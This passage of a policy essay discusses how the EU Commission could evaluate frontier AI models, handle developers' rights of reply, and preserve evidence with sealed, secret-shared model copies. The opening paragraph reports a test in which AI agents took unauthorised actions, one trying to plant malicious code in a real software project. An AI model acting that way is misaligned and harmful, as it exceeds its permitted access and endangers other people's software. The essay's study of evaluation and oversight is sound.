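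The reason for the refusal is unclear. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. In that earlier test, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. Ticong doesn't say that this led to the refusal, but the test shows that a developer's concern about an evaluator's security can be genuine.

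Whatever the reason, the institute lost the chance to find faults that Anthropic could have fixed before launch. When access is voluntary, a developer can grant it generously for years and then withhold it for the model that matters most. A regulator with a legal right to examine the model could have insisted on access, and a developer worried about the regulator's security could have asked for stricter conditions.

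### What a legal case requires

An evaluation that could lead to a fine has to satisfy more people than one meant to advise a developer. The Census Bureau avoids this problem with the statistical-purposes rule, but the AI Office gathers evidence in order to act on it.

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, for example that a model gave useful instructions 10 of the 500 times an examiner asked it how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer must get at least 21 days to reply. A draft had allowed only 14, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting evidence.

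The developer may also see the documents behind the findings, with other people's secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file apart from the authorities' internal papers, but they can't show it to the developer. The Commission can make them read some or all of it on its own premises, in which case the Commission runs the controlled environment that the developer's advisers visit.

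This is a problem for secret tests. To dispute the finding about viruses, the developer's experts need to see the 500 questions, the answers and how they were judged. Once the developer itself has seen the questions, the Commission can't safely use them again. Restricting the test material to outside experts protects it better, but they may need the developer's engineers to explain why the model behaved as it did.

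The developer can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. *Recital 169* confirms that the court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, so a developer could challenge an order to provide its weights without waiting for a fine.

The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A judge could therefore be hearing a case in the late 2030s about a model that the developer replaced in 2027.

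### Which of these need a retained copy?

The Commission can preserve a lot of evidence without keeping the weights. The questions, the answers, the examiner's programs and a record of the settings would fit on an ordinary laptop. The developer has its own copy of the weights, so it can answer the findings without the Commission having one. A court can also use the documents to decide many disputes, such as whether the Commission gave the developer enough time to reply.

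Repeating the test is harder. If the developer reruns it and gets no dangerous answers, the original finding may have been wrong, the developer may have used a different model, or the rerun may have missed the dangerous answers by chance. A model's answers vary, so one that gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time has a 13% chance of giving none in 100 independent attempts. Only more tests on the same model can settle the dispute, so someone must have kept that model.

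The simplest solution is to require the developer to keep the model. Article 75a lets the AI Office order a company to retain data and documents, but only for the AI systems that the article covers. Article 92 and the 2026 regulation contain no such power. The Commission might be able to make retention a condition of access, or use Article 75a if the model also runs the developer's own chatbot. A clear rule would be better, because a developer could delete the model while the Commission's power to require retention was in dispute.

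If the examiner recorded the model's digital fingerprint on the day of the test, the examiner could later use it to check whether the developer had kept the same file. But nobody can rebuild a model from its fingerprint, so if the developer had deleted the file, the fingerprint could only show that a substitute was not the tested model.

A sealed copy would protect against deletion. The developer would encrypt the model and deposit it with the Commission or a third party, which couldn't open it alone. The developer shouldn't hold the only key, because it could falsely claim to have lost it. Secret sharing, a standard method, can divide the key among the developer, the Commission and a neutral party so that any two of them can recover it.

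Secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. The key is a number k, and the line is y = k + ax, where a is chosen at random. Each party receives a different point on the line. For every possible k, there is a line that passes through a given party's point, so one party alone learns nothing about the key. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line, and the key is its value where x is zero. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, but the principle is the same.

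If the developer refused to cooperate with a court, the Commission and the neutral party could open the copy together. A court-appointed expert could then repeat the virus test without relying on the developer's servers. A thief who stole the encrypted file would still need two of the three key shares to open it.

The expert would need the weights, the software that ran the model, its instructions and safety filters, and the settings used in the test, so the seal would have to cover all of them. After ten years, she might struggle to find chips that could run the old software. Before sealing, somebody would have to check that the copy worked and matched the model the examiner had tested, perhaps by running a few of the original questions inside an enclave.

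A sealed copy is still a form of custody, because somebody has to store the file and guard the shares of the key. Keeping one for every routine evaluation would be excessive. But when a model has failed a serious test, a sealed copy would let the Commission delete its working files and still have evidence to show a judge.
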